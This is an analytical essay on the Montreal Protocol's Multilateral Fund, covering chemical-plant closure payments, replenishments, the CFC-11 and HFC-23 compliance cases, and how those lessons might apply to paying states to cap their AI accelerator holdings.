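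Some of the early money may have paid for retiring idle plants. Payments would also decline under the lost-profit method, since a plant that closes shortly before the deadline gives up fewer years of legal sales. Whatever the reason, China received a large share of the money for a small part of the work, so the Fund has less to withhold if China misses a later target.

China has so far been ahead of schedule. Its HCFC production in 2024 was 61% below the starting level, while the Protocol required a 35% cut. To meet the 2025 limit, China had to cut production by about another 17% from the 2024 amount. China enforces the cuts through production quotas, and its national plan repeats the Protocol's targets for 2025 and 2030, according to Climate Cooperation China.

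Use can continue after production falls, because buyers can store the chemical. EIA (2025) calculated that overproduction of HCFCs could supply 1.7 years of consumption at the level allowed in 2025. Inspecting only the plants would miss those stocks, just as inspecting only chip factories would miss accelerators bought earlier.

China is the only country for which the panel budgeted HCFC plant closures, although seven developing countries made HCFCs during the past decade. The Committee has urged South Korea not to ask for money. Venezuela has promised to ban production by January 2027 on the understanding that it will receive no additional funding. India asked for an audit of its plants, a usual step towards compensation, but Committee members had its closure plan removed from the Fund's business plan. They may have been reluctant because the $82 million agreement of 1999 already covered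 India's eventual HCFC closures. An owner loses much the same profit in any of these countries, so the right to compensation depends heavily on the country's status and its earlier agreements.

### Plans for HFC plants

HFC producers may be the next to claim compensation. They can claim for lost profit, worker costs and dismantling, and also, like other chemical producers, for research, patents and plant conversion. The Committee will decide compensation case by case once countries have officially reported their production. The same Chinese industry could therefore receive money for giving up CFCs, then HCFCs, and then the HFCs that replaced them.

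No HFC closure price exists yet, so the panel has used the HCFC figure of $0.86 a kilogram for China and a figure of $1.50 for India. At $0.86, closing plants with output equal to China's 2024 production would cost about $619 million. The actual cost could be quite different because the Protocol never requires China to stop production completely. The final step, in 2045, is an 80% cut measured by warming effect, which producers can partly achieve by switching to HFCs that cause less warming.

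For 2027–2029, the panel budgets $2 million to prepare plans for China and India, and nothing for closures. In its text, the panel gives China's 2024 production as 70% of its baseline and India's as 78%, but the figures in its table work out to 83% and 68%. Both sets of figures are within China's 2029 limit of 90% and India's 2028 freeze, so under a strict compliance test neither country needs to close anything yet. Under the same test, a state with fewer accelerators than its quota would receive nothing, even if it had planned to buy many more.

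## Who paid into the Fund, from London in 1990 to Kigali in 2026

When the Executive Committee promised China $150 million in 1999, the Fund held less than a seventh of that amount. China had to trust other governments to keep paying for ten years. A state that accepts a compute quota in return for yearly payments would have to trust its payers in the same way, so it matters how developed countries came to promise the money and how reliably they have paid.

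### The London bargain

When ministers met in London in June 1990, the Protocol had been in force for almost 18 months, but India and China had not joined. The two countries had over a third of the world's people but used only a few percent of its CFCs. The treaty could not have protected the ozone layer for long without them, because their use was likely to grow quickly as millions of households bought their first refrigerator. At 0.3 kilograms a head, the limit for Article 5 status, their two billion people would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half the world's use in 1986.

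Their objection was partly about responsibility. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. Both governments also worried about getting the technology, because a few Western companies controlled much of the know-how for making substitutes. India had built up its own CFC industry and did not want to replace it with expensive imports. Both governments therefore asked for money on top of existing aid, as a treaty obligation rather than charity, and for access to the technology on fair terms. India also wanted its duty to cut CFCs to depend on receiving the money and the technology.

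In May 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush opposed a new fund and proposed that the World Bank use money it already had. The American share would be small, about a quarter of the total or $20 million a year, and a federal tax on CFCs introduced that January raised many times as much in its first year. Officials worried more about the precedent, because talks on a climate treaty were about to begin and developing countries could ask for a similar but far larger fund. Members of Congress, allied governments and American chemical companies pressed the administration to reconsider, and it dropped its opposition in mid-June.

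Article 10 of the amended Protocol offers Washington some reassurance by setting up the Fund "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. This wording did little to prevent a precedent, since the 1992 climate and biodiversity treaties include a similar funding promise.

The members agreed on up to $240 million for 1991 to 1993. They committed $160 million at the outset and would add $80 million, usually described as $40 million each, if India and China joined. This meant the payers would not have to raise money for countries that stayed out, and smaller developing countries would not have to share the original $160 million with India and China. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

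India got something close to the automatic release it wanted. Under Article 5, a developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" can notify the Ozone Secretariat that it cannot comply because the money or technology has been inadequate. The members must then decide what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they have met.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

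Holdouts also had a commercial reason to join. Article 4 of the Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. From 1993 members also had to refuse refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and certain other goods from non-members that contained the chemicals. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans only by submitting data showing that it was making the same cuts as members.

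South Korea exported cars and electrical goods to members, so staying out could have cost it a lot, and it joined in 1992. India and China were less exposed because they made their own CFCs and had large home markets. Without the Fund, the threat to their trade might not have persuaded them to join. But the money and the trade bans arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced their decisions.

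Members still use trade in this way. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first such suspension, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The ban on HFC trade with countries outside the Kigali Amendment starts in 2033. By November 2026, allAfrica reported, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, and Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Kazakhstan were among the 22 that had not.

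Members of a compute agreement could likewise refuse to sell accelerators to states outside it. That would put pressure on a country that imports its chips, but a country able to make its own would be in much the same position as India in 1990.

### Who pays, and how much

Only developed countries have to contribute to the Fund. Each country's share follows the scale that the United Nations uses to divide its own budget, which depends mainly on national income. The members rescale these shares so that the paying countries cover the whole amount, and they limit any one country to 22% of the total. In simplified form:

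contribution = new money × (country's UN share ÷ combined UN shares of all payers), up to 22% of the new money

The United States is assessed at the limit. Its assessment for 2024–2026 was about $116 million, or $39 million a year. A country can deliver up to a fifth of its contribution as projects run by its own agencies. France delivered part of the refrigerator plant project in Zimbabwe this way.

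China now pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget but owes the Fund nothing, because it still has Article 5 status. The Protocol encourages such countries to contribute voluntarily. A compute fund that fixed its payers and recipients at the start could have the same problem within a decade or two, particularly if a recipient's AI industry grew quickly.

Many countries pay in their own currency at a rate fixed in advance. Members introduced this option in 1999 to make payment simpler and more punctual, and it is not supposed to reduce the Fund's resources, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (2026). But it shifts exchange-rate risk to the Fund. If a country's currency loses 10% against the dollar after members fix the rate, the Fund receives 10% fewer dollars from that country.

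The members decide every three years how much money the Fund will have. Each replenishment combines new contributions with money left over from earlier periods.

| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, with interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | none | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
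| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The figures up to 2026 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and the last row comes from allAfrica. The total for 2024–2026 was a record in large part because of money carried over from earlier periods. New contributions were only 5% higher than in 2018–2020, while the amount carried over was about eleven times as large.

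### How the panel estimates the need

Before each replenishment, the members ask the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, their group of outside experts, to estimate what compliance will cost. They debate a first report in the summer and can ask for further calculations. They then negotiate the size of the replenishment at their yearly meeting.

For HCFCs in 2027–2029, the panel took the manufacturers' share of the consumption that countries could still claim money for and multiplied it by a price per kilogram, trying both past averages and the Fund's thresholds. It then deducted 15% for foreign ownership. Because countries must finish almost all of this work by 2030, it assigned 90% of the cost to 2027–2029.

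HFC costs were harder to estimate because few projects had got far enough to provide historical prices. The panel relied on the guidelines and expert advice, and calculated costs with and without the higher ceilings for small firms. It estimated the total for the nine years to 2035, then divided it between three replenishments, either gradually or with more of the money early on.

In May 2026 the panel put the total for 2027–2029 at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. More than half of the $473 million difference reflects a decision about when to pay rather than uncertainty about the cost of compliance. Paying earlier for HFC cuts adds $268 million to this period but leaves the nine-year cost about the same. The choice of HCFC prices accounts for another $122 million, and the treatment of small firms for the remaining $83 million.

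Several payers thought even the lower figure was too high. At a meeting in Bangkok in July, the United States complained that the panel had focused on "costing out scenarios that are maximalist", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Australia and the United States argued that the previous replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand regretted the large sum left unspent. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the members to provide the amount the panel said was necessary.

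Much of the disagreement was about where to measure cuts from. The panel measured the required cuts from each country's baseline, whereas Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted it to use actual consumption. Suppose a country has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes, must use no more than 900 by 2029 and now uses 800. The panel's method budgets for a cut of 100 tonnes, but a payer can object that the country already complies. The country might answer that its use will grow again as more people buy air conditioners.

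The panel also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment in April would join by 2029, and it conceded to Japan that this was optimistic. But it left out the cost of the offices that manage projects. The panel calculated that adding this cost and dropping the deduction for foreign ownership could raise its total by about 15%.

When the members met in Kigali in November, the range had fallen slightly, to $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. KT Press, a Rwandan news site, credited these figures to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the campaign group that had criticised China's HCFC agreement. allAfrica credited them to the panel, which is almost certainly right, since both ends of the range are within 5% of the panel's figures from May. The campaign group itself recommended a replenishment of around $965 million, the same as the last one.

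### What the members agreed in Kigali

The members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) gives the same total. It is 28% less than the previous replenishment, and between 41% and 57% of what the panel thought necessary. New contributions fell by almost a third, to $360 million, the lowest since the Fund's first three years. US consumer prices have more than doubled since then, so in real terms the developed countries promised less in 2026 than in 1990.

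Unspent money is probably the main reason for the fall. If the Fund had $965 million for 2024–2026 and $335 million was left, it used roughly $630 million. The new total is about a tenth higher than that. The negotiators seem to have started from what the Fund had spent, as the payers had urged in July, rather than from the panel's model. Pressure on national budgets, which allAfrica mentioned during the talks, presumably made the lower figure more attractive.

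Spending on HFCs has been slow. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) put the total for first-stage national HFC plans at $174.5 million for 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each. In December 2025, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) urged the Committee to spend more of its budget and called the underspending a missed opportunity rather than prudence. Money that the Committee does not spend in one period reduces what contributing countries have to pay in the next.

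The $695 million replenishment is low, but it may be enough until 2029 if countries are as far ahead of their targets as the payers believe. Covering the need will be harder afterwards, when most developing countries have to cut HFCs by 30% by 2035. The estimates that allAfrica reported include another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600 million to $700 million for 2033–2035. Including the current period, the total is roughly $3 billion or more over nine years, while three rounds of new contributions at the Kigali level would raise $1.08 billion.

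### Late and missing payments

Governments have agreed to contribute about $5.2 billion in new money for the years up to 2026. By the end of 2025, the Committee had approved $4.38 billion for 144 countries, and 87% of the projects are complete. Part of the difference between the two amounts is money not yet assigned to a project, and part is money that governments promised but did not pay on time.

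In the 1990s, Russia and other countries of the former Soviet bloc owed most of the overdue contributions. They counted as developed countries, and their UN shares were slow to reflect the collapse of their economies. The Fund had no practical way to make them pay. A payer can become much poorer within a few years of signing, which is a weakness of assessing contributions by national income.

Some later delays had more to do with process. The replenishment for 2021–2023 should have been ready before the period began, but the pandemic prevented delegates from meeting to negotiate. The members adopted it in July 2022, halfway through the three years, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). At the same meeting they decided that $246 million due to the Fund in 2018–2020 would not be used until after 2023. That sum probably accounts for more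 than half of the money carried into 2024–2026.

The Ozone Secretariat, which organises the members' meetings, has its own much smaller trust fund and routinely expects late payments. Its projections for the end of 2026 assume that it will receive only 70% to 80% of contributions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, without changes, its cash could fall below the required reserve by 2031.

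### Promises that last three years

The treaty obliges developed countries to pay the agreed incremental costs, but they negotiate the amount every three years, and each new set of ministers can reduce it. No government has ever promised the Fund a particular sum over decades. Developed countries have still contributed in every period since 1991, through recessions, wars and many changes of government. From 1994 to 2026, new contributions stayed between $400 million and $526 million per period. A recipient could reasonably have expected the payments to continue, but not to keep up with inflation. Adjusted for inflation, the new contributions for 2024–2026 were worth over 40% less than those for 1994–1996.

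The payers could contribute this steadily because the Fund cost them little. Even $526 million over three years, divided among several dozen countries, is too small for any finance minister to save much by cancelling it. Payments large enough to compensate a major AI power would attract far more attention at each renewal.

The Fund's recipients also needed the money for a limited time. A refrigerator factory converts once, and the owner of a chemical plant has little reason to rebuild it after dismantling the equipment. A compute quota, however, has to hold every year. If payments stopped in the twelfth year, the state could start buying accelerators again, which gives it more power over its payers than a factory owner had. But it would still have spent eleven years falling behind any rival with a larger quota, and resuming purchases would not make up for the lost time. It would therefore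 have good reason to ask for several years' payments in advance, held by a third party, and for the right to exceed its quota if a payment was missed.

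## The Fund's compliance record and the CFC-11 and HFC-23 emissions

Payers risk that a recipient will accept the money and keep making the chemical. Official figures suggest this has rarely happened. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press, although the Protocol's definition of production excludes chemicals made as feedstock.

The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of 19 governments that reviews the international bodies they finance, examined the Fund in 2019. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) concluded that the Fund had achieved, or was on track to achieve, the vast majority of the Protocol's targets for Article 5 countries. The reviewers praised the independent checks that come before each instalment. They were less impressed by the Fund's own evaluations,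 which described results without explaining them. They also wanted the Fund to do more to make its results last. The review was not entirely independent, because MOPAN's members include the United States, Japan and Germany, three of the Fund's main contributors.

### What happens when a country misses a target

The members' meeting of November 2025 was the first to deal with data for 2024, when most developing countries had to freeze their use of HFCs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), members took up new or continuing breaches by North Korea, Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia. All but Tajikistan have Article 5 status, and these four make up about 3% of the countries that the Fund supports. Four other members, including Iceland, had failed to report their 2024 data on time.

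The Protocol's non-compliance procedure dates from 1992. A case begins when a country reports its own difficulties, another member complains, or the Ozone Secretariat notices a problem in the yearly data. It then goes to an Implementation Committee of ten countries, two from each of five regions, as the Ozone Secretariat explains. The committee discusses the problem with the government concerned and recommends a response to the full meeting of members, which decides.

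Members usually ask a country that is out of compliance for an explanation and a plan with a limit for each year until it complies again. They offer help first, then issue a formal caution, and suspend treaty rights only as a last resort. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, proposed to return to its HFC limit by 2035. Members thought that was slow, but they let the country wait to revise its plan until the Executive Committee had approved its HFC funding. They also cautioned it that they would consider further measures if it failed. Members suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs only after it had repeatedly exceeded the limits it had promised to meet.

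Some apparent breaches are caused by errors in the baseline. Members gave Mali a choice between submitting a plan of action and asking to correct the data behind its HFC baseline. At the same meeting they approved baseline revisions for 11 other countries, including Brazil and Nigeria. A higher baseline raises every later limit, so a compute treaty would need a similar way to correct honest mistakes without letting countries claim false ones to raise their limits.

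The procedure relies mainly on what governments report. If a government doesn't know about an illegal factory, or chooses not to mention it, its figures still look compliant, as China's did for about five years.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Protocol banned nearly all production from 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to keep falling slowly.

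They can check this without asking any government. Stations far from industry measure how much of the gas the air contains, and chemists know roughly how fast it breaks down. In simplified form:

yearly emissions = yearly increase in the amount in the air + amount that broke down during the year

In May 2018 scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and several universities reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They calculated that emissions since 2013 had been about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year higher than before. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024) recounts what followed.

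Readings from the remote stations suggested that the gas came from East Asia, but researchers could not identify the country from them. They needed stations close enough to record individual plumes of polluted air, such as Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju. They combined the peaks in Gosan's readings with weather models to work out where the air had been. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated that yearly emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000), mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but few stations covered Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

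The Environmental Investigation Agency meanwhile bought chemical samples from Chinese suppliers online and tested them. It found CFC-11 in the ready-mixed liquids that foam makers use, and estimated that China had emitted between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes of the chemical a year from 2012 to 2017. The group suspected that some firms had gone back to CFC-11, despite the ban, because it was cheaper. China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012. In 2013 it began to phase out the HCFC that foam makers used, and HCFC prices rose.

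China's delegates at first called the group's report "baseless accusations". Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes of the chemical, about 0.2% of the extra amount entering the air each year. Either the inspectors arrived after most producers had stopped, or they missed most of the trade. In November China acknowledged that its monitoring was "extremely weak".

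China ran a second campaign in 2019, using portable detectors. It also set up a hotline that rewards informants, began monitoring carbon tetrachloride (the raw material for CFC-11), and raised its penalties in 2024. Emissions fell sharply, soon enough to avoid substantially delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Yang argues that this response also spared China formal blame and punishment.

All three sites that inspectors found producing illegal CFC-11 were small and clandestine. No one has shown that any of it came from the large plants that the Fund had paid China to close. Officials often inspect China's roughly 50 registered producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but the country also has a great many small foam makers. The closure agreement removed the capacity it named but could not prevent others from adding small amounts of new capacity.

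### What changed after CFC-11

The Executive Committee had little money left to withhold for CFCs, because its ten-year closure agreement with China dated from 1999. It asked China for progress reports on enforcement. Japan also applied pressure in 2018 by telling the other members that it might struggle to justify its current contributions if production in Article 5 countries continued.

Some members were also disturbed that outsiders had caught the breach. Members have since tried to extend the network of monitoring stations, but with small sums. They approved $400,000 in 2024 to assess possible sites, and in 2025 they allowed the Ozone Secretariat to spend $100,000 on the next steps. They also asked the Executive Committee to consider paying for a few pilot stations, and the expert panel included money for regional monitoring in its cost estimate for 2027–2029. If the Committee agrees,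 the Fund would start paying for measurements that could show its own recipients' reports to be wrong.

Reforms to catch illegal trade have moved more slowly, and members put off a decision on them in 2025. In July 2026 the African countries proposed a checklist for import and export licensing, and Canada, the European Union and others made a similar proposal. Several developing countries had objected to more reporting and to any link between their licensing systems and compliance.

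### HFC-23 from registered factories

HFC-23, the waste gas from making HCFC-22, warms the climate about 14,600 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and an incinerator can destroy it at relatively low cost, according to Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*. The Kigali Amendment requires members to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". All the countries that report making HCFC-22 had accepted this duty by the end of 2023.

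TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, sets the reported figures beside the measured ones.

| HFC-23, in tonnes | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waste gas that HCFC and HFC factories report generating | 24,376 | 23,809 |
| Waste gas that they report emitting | 959 | 1,003 |
| Estimated emissions from other known sources | 500–2,500 a year | 500–2,500 a year |
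| Emissions calculated from the air | 14,000 ± 1,000 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

The factories in effect report letting about 4% of the gas escape. If they were responsible for everything in the air, the share would be almost 60%. Other known sources, including the production of materials such as Teflon, bring the expected total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes a year, which leaves at least about 10,000 tonnes unexplained. That amount has the same warming effect as about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

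A rough calculation reproduces the measured total of HFC-23 emissions in 2023. One part per trillion of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. The concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion in 2023, which adds about 12,000 tonnes. The gas survives for more than 200 years, so only about 2,000 tonnes of the existing stock broke down that year. Adding the two gives emissions of about 14,000 tonnes. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Protocol's scientific panel obtained 14,200 tonnes from a fuller model.

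For two decades before 2015, reported and measured HFC-23 emissions agreed well. The gap between them then widened until 2018, while a few developing countries reported that they were destroying more of their HFC-23. The timing suggests that some of this destruction never took place, though an unknown source of the gas could also explain the gap.

China generated 79% of the world's reported HFC-23 in 2023 and reported emitting 900 tonnes. Measurements at Gosan put emissions from eastern China alone at 5,600 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 700. This difference explains about 40% of the global gap between reported and measured emissions, and much of the rest is unexplained. Countries with at least partial measurements generate 93% of the reported HFC-23, yet the measured regions account for only 43% of emissions. Western China is one of the areas the stations don't cover. India, Russia and the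 United States also make HCFC-22, and atmospheric scientists have no recent estimates of their HFC-23 emissions.

HFC-23 emissions from eastern China peaked at 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and global emissions fell by 16% from their peak even though factories reported making more HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues consider better destruction of HFC-23 one plausible reason.

Members still disagree about what to do. In November 2025 one delegation wanted the expert panels to examine the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the final text did not name one. Members also removed a request for the Fund to give developing countries adequate money to reduce HFC-23. They asked for another update and invited countries to explain voluntarily how they calculate their emissions. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* argues that the discrepancy raises doubts about compliance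 with the Kigali Amendment. But the amendment's standard, "to the extent practicable", is hard to enforce, and no one has traced the unexplained emissions to particular factories.

China's 2013 closure agreement with the Fund required only "best efforts" on by-products. Emissions since then suggest that such a clause has little effect.

### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Before the Kigali Amendment, factories could earn money by burning their waste HFC-23. The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let companies in developed countries meet their targets by buying credits from projects in developing ones. One credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne received 11,700 credits.

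Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and produces 200 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product, a rate of 2%. At €10 a credit, the factory earns €23.4 million by burning the HFC-23. If the manager runs the process carelessly and the rate rises to 3%, the factory earns another €11.7 million, and the incinerator costs only slightly more to run.

Michael Wara, a legal scholar at Stanford University, estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the HFC-23 credits issued up to 2012 would be worth about €4.7 billion, while paying factories directly to destroy the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant they produced.

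The scheme's designers had expected some of this, so they admitted only existing factories and limited the amount of waste gas that could earn credits. In 2011, Lambert Schneider tested these safeguards using the factories' own monitoring reports. He found that two plants had generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. In 2015, he and Anja Kollmuss found a stronger effect in Russia, where plants in a related scheme raised their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra gas. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

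The Fund avoids this problem by basing its payments on the cost of destroying the gas or converting the factory. Carbon credits were based on the value of the avoided harm, which for HFC-23 was far greater than the cost. A compute fund could repeat the mistake by paying a flat sum for each retired accelerator. If it offered $10,000 for a chip that sells second-hand for $4,000, owners would buy old chips just to retire them. A cut-off date would prevent this only if inspectors could tell when each chip had arrived.

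### How much the Fund's money achieved

MOPAN credits the Fund with "significantly contributing" to the phase-out, but MOPAN's method could not show what would have happened without the money. Countries received the Fund's help at about the same time as substitutes became cheaper and trade restrictions took effect. Developed countries gave up CFCs without payment, although many of them had companies that expected to sell the substitutes.

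James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) tried to separate the treaty's effect from self-interest by studying cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the Protocol's limits had much force. Richer and politically freer countries cut more, a pattern consistent with governments doing what already suited them. This weakens the claim that the treaty caused the early cuts. The study provides little evidence about the Fund, which did not yet exist, or about the poorer countries that later received its money.

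Comparing countries just above and just below 0.3 kilograms per person, the limit for Article 5 status, would be a poor test of the effect of the Fund's money. Few countries were close to the limit, and those below it got later deadlines as well as money, so the comparison would mix the two effects.

Foam makers went back to CFC-11, a banned chemical, when its replacement became expensive, long after the Fund had paid to close the plants. This suggests that many firms had complied because substitutes were cheap, and that a payment made years earlier was not enough to keep them compliant once prices rose.

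The HFC-23 case comes closer to testing the effect of money alone, because a factory that burns the waste gas gets no new product to sell. The gap between reported and measured emissions opened in 2015, the year the market for HFC-23 credits ended. Some factories may have turned off their incinerators when the payments stopped. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel told members in 2025 that any such link would be speculative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and nobody has published the plant records that could settle the question.

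The evidence suggests that the Fund's money helped bring countries into the treaty and paid for earlier conversions, while affordable substitutes kept most companies from going back. Without such a substitute, a compute quota would have to rely on continued payment, inspection or fear of a rival's response.

### Checking that chips are out of use

Released CFC-11 mixes in the atmosphere, so scientists knew the size of the breach before they knew who was responsible. A hidden accelerator leaves no comparable trace. The closest equivalent to an atmospheric total is the number of chips manufactured, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could compare that number with the number owners declare.

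Today the comparison would be largely inconclusive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that about 4.5 million frontier AI chips have no known corporate owner. Most are probably doing ordinary work, but a gap that large could hide many clusters of 100,000 chips.

Retired chips raise a further difficulty. A chemical company that dismantles a plant must build another before it can resume production. An owner of accelerators has several ways to take them out of use, and each leaves a different risk:

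| What the owner does | What inspectors could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the chips | Serial numbers and the destruction itself | The owner buys new chips |
| Sells them abroad | Export and delivery records | The owner rents them back remotely |
| Hands them to a third party | Regular counts in storage | The state seizes them in a crisis |
| Leaves them switched off in a sealed building | Seals, cameras and electricity use | The owner breaks the seals and restarts within days |

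Destroying the chips is the closest match to the Fund's rule on old equipment, but it is the most wasteful option because the chips might have been useful for permitted work. Switching them off costs less but is weaker evidence of compliance, because electricity use can show that a declared hall is idle but not whether the owner has another hall elsewhere.

Recent research on verification is more hopeful about declared sites than about hidden ones, which Koopmanschap and Barten found to be the weak point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large AI projects. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The study concludes that states could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the necessary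 tools still have to be built or tested.

The CFC-11 case supports relying on people as well as instruments. Atmospheric measurements revealed unexpected emissions, but it took undercover buyers to find out which industry was using the chemical. Employees who install or maintain a secret data centre could provide similar leads if they had a safe way to report it.

Compute inspectors would have much less time, though. The extra CFC-11 emissions continued for about five years before anyone published evidence of them, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues in less than six hours.

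The Protocol's patient treatment of breaches is therefore a poor guide to handling the most serious ones. Asking for an explanation by next March and offering help makes sense when a small country has too few customs officers. It would accomplish little after a government had secretly trained a forbidden model, since the payer could stop the next instalment but could not get rid of the model. A compute treaty might keep the Protocol's procedure for late reports and small excesses, but it would also need inspectors with the right to enter a suspected site within hours.

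## Pricing a cut in one country's AI chips by the Fund's rules

Suppose a state has 50,000 AI chips installed and another 50,000 on order when it accepts a quota of 40,000. It has to retire 10,000 chips, and the 50,000 on order will never arrive. The state would count all 60,000 chips as forgone compute.

To keep the arithmetic simple, every chip in this example is a B300, the top model in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the installed ones are a year old. American sellers list a server with eight B300s at $770,000 to $1.2 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). That is $96,000 to $150,000 a chip, including its share of the server. A buyer ordering 50,000 chips would probably pay close to the lower figure, so the example uses $100,000.

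A real state would own a mixture of chips and retire the oldest first, which would cost less. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* records a Chinese offer to sell an H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, or roughly $58,000 a chip, but says that a single quote does not establish the market level.

### Retiring 10,000 chips

The Fund's list of payable costs includes "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of productive capacity, and an accelerator that a treaty switches off early fits that description fairly well. The owner's loss on the hardware is:

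hardware loss = purchase price − depreciation − resale value

Depreciation depends on how long a chip lasts. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that sceptics of the AI boom say three years, companies use six in their accounts, and chips last seven to nine in practice. Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Breakdowns are also rare. An American academic cluster ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, and had to replace only six cards.

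A six-year life has some commercial support. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that lenders to CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, agreed to write the chips off evenly over six years, with no value at the end. Meta uses five and a half years for most of its servers. A year after purchase, a $100,000 chip has a book value of $83,333 on a six-year life and $66,667 on a three-year one, so an owner seeking compensation would argue for a long life. The payer could hold each owner to the useful life in its published accounts, which the owner chose before there was any compensation to claim.

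Resale value makes a bigger difference. The owner recovers $500 million if it can sell the 10,000 chips for half their original price, and nothing if it destroys them. The Fund prefers the most cost-effective option, which would be a sale, but inspectors would prefer destruction, which costs $500 million more in this example. The owner may not be free to sell, since the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell the servers.

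Half price may be too pessimistic. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents for Nvidia's chips 9% to 143% higher than they would be under a six-year straight-line decline. With rents that high, a buyer might pay more than book value, in which case the owner would lose nothing on the hardware. On the other hand, an unusual number of used B300s came up for sale after the American export rule of November 2026.

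Removing the chips also leaves buildings and power equipment unused. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, 10,000 chips need 20 megawatts. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, puts the cost of capacity at roughly "15 billion a gigawatt". Feeley takes this to include the servers, but a gigawatt would power 500,000 B300s, which alone would cost $50 billion. The example therefore treats Zuckerberg's figure as the price of buildings and power equipment, which comes to $300 million for 20 megawatts. If the owner writes that off over 20 years, $285 million remains after the first year.

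The owner loses that $285 million only if it can't find another tenant. The Fund's list covers how far existing infrastructure could serve "alternative uses", and a hall with power and cooling suits ordinary cloud computing. If a new tenant arrives after a year, the owner loses only about $15 million.

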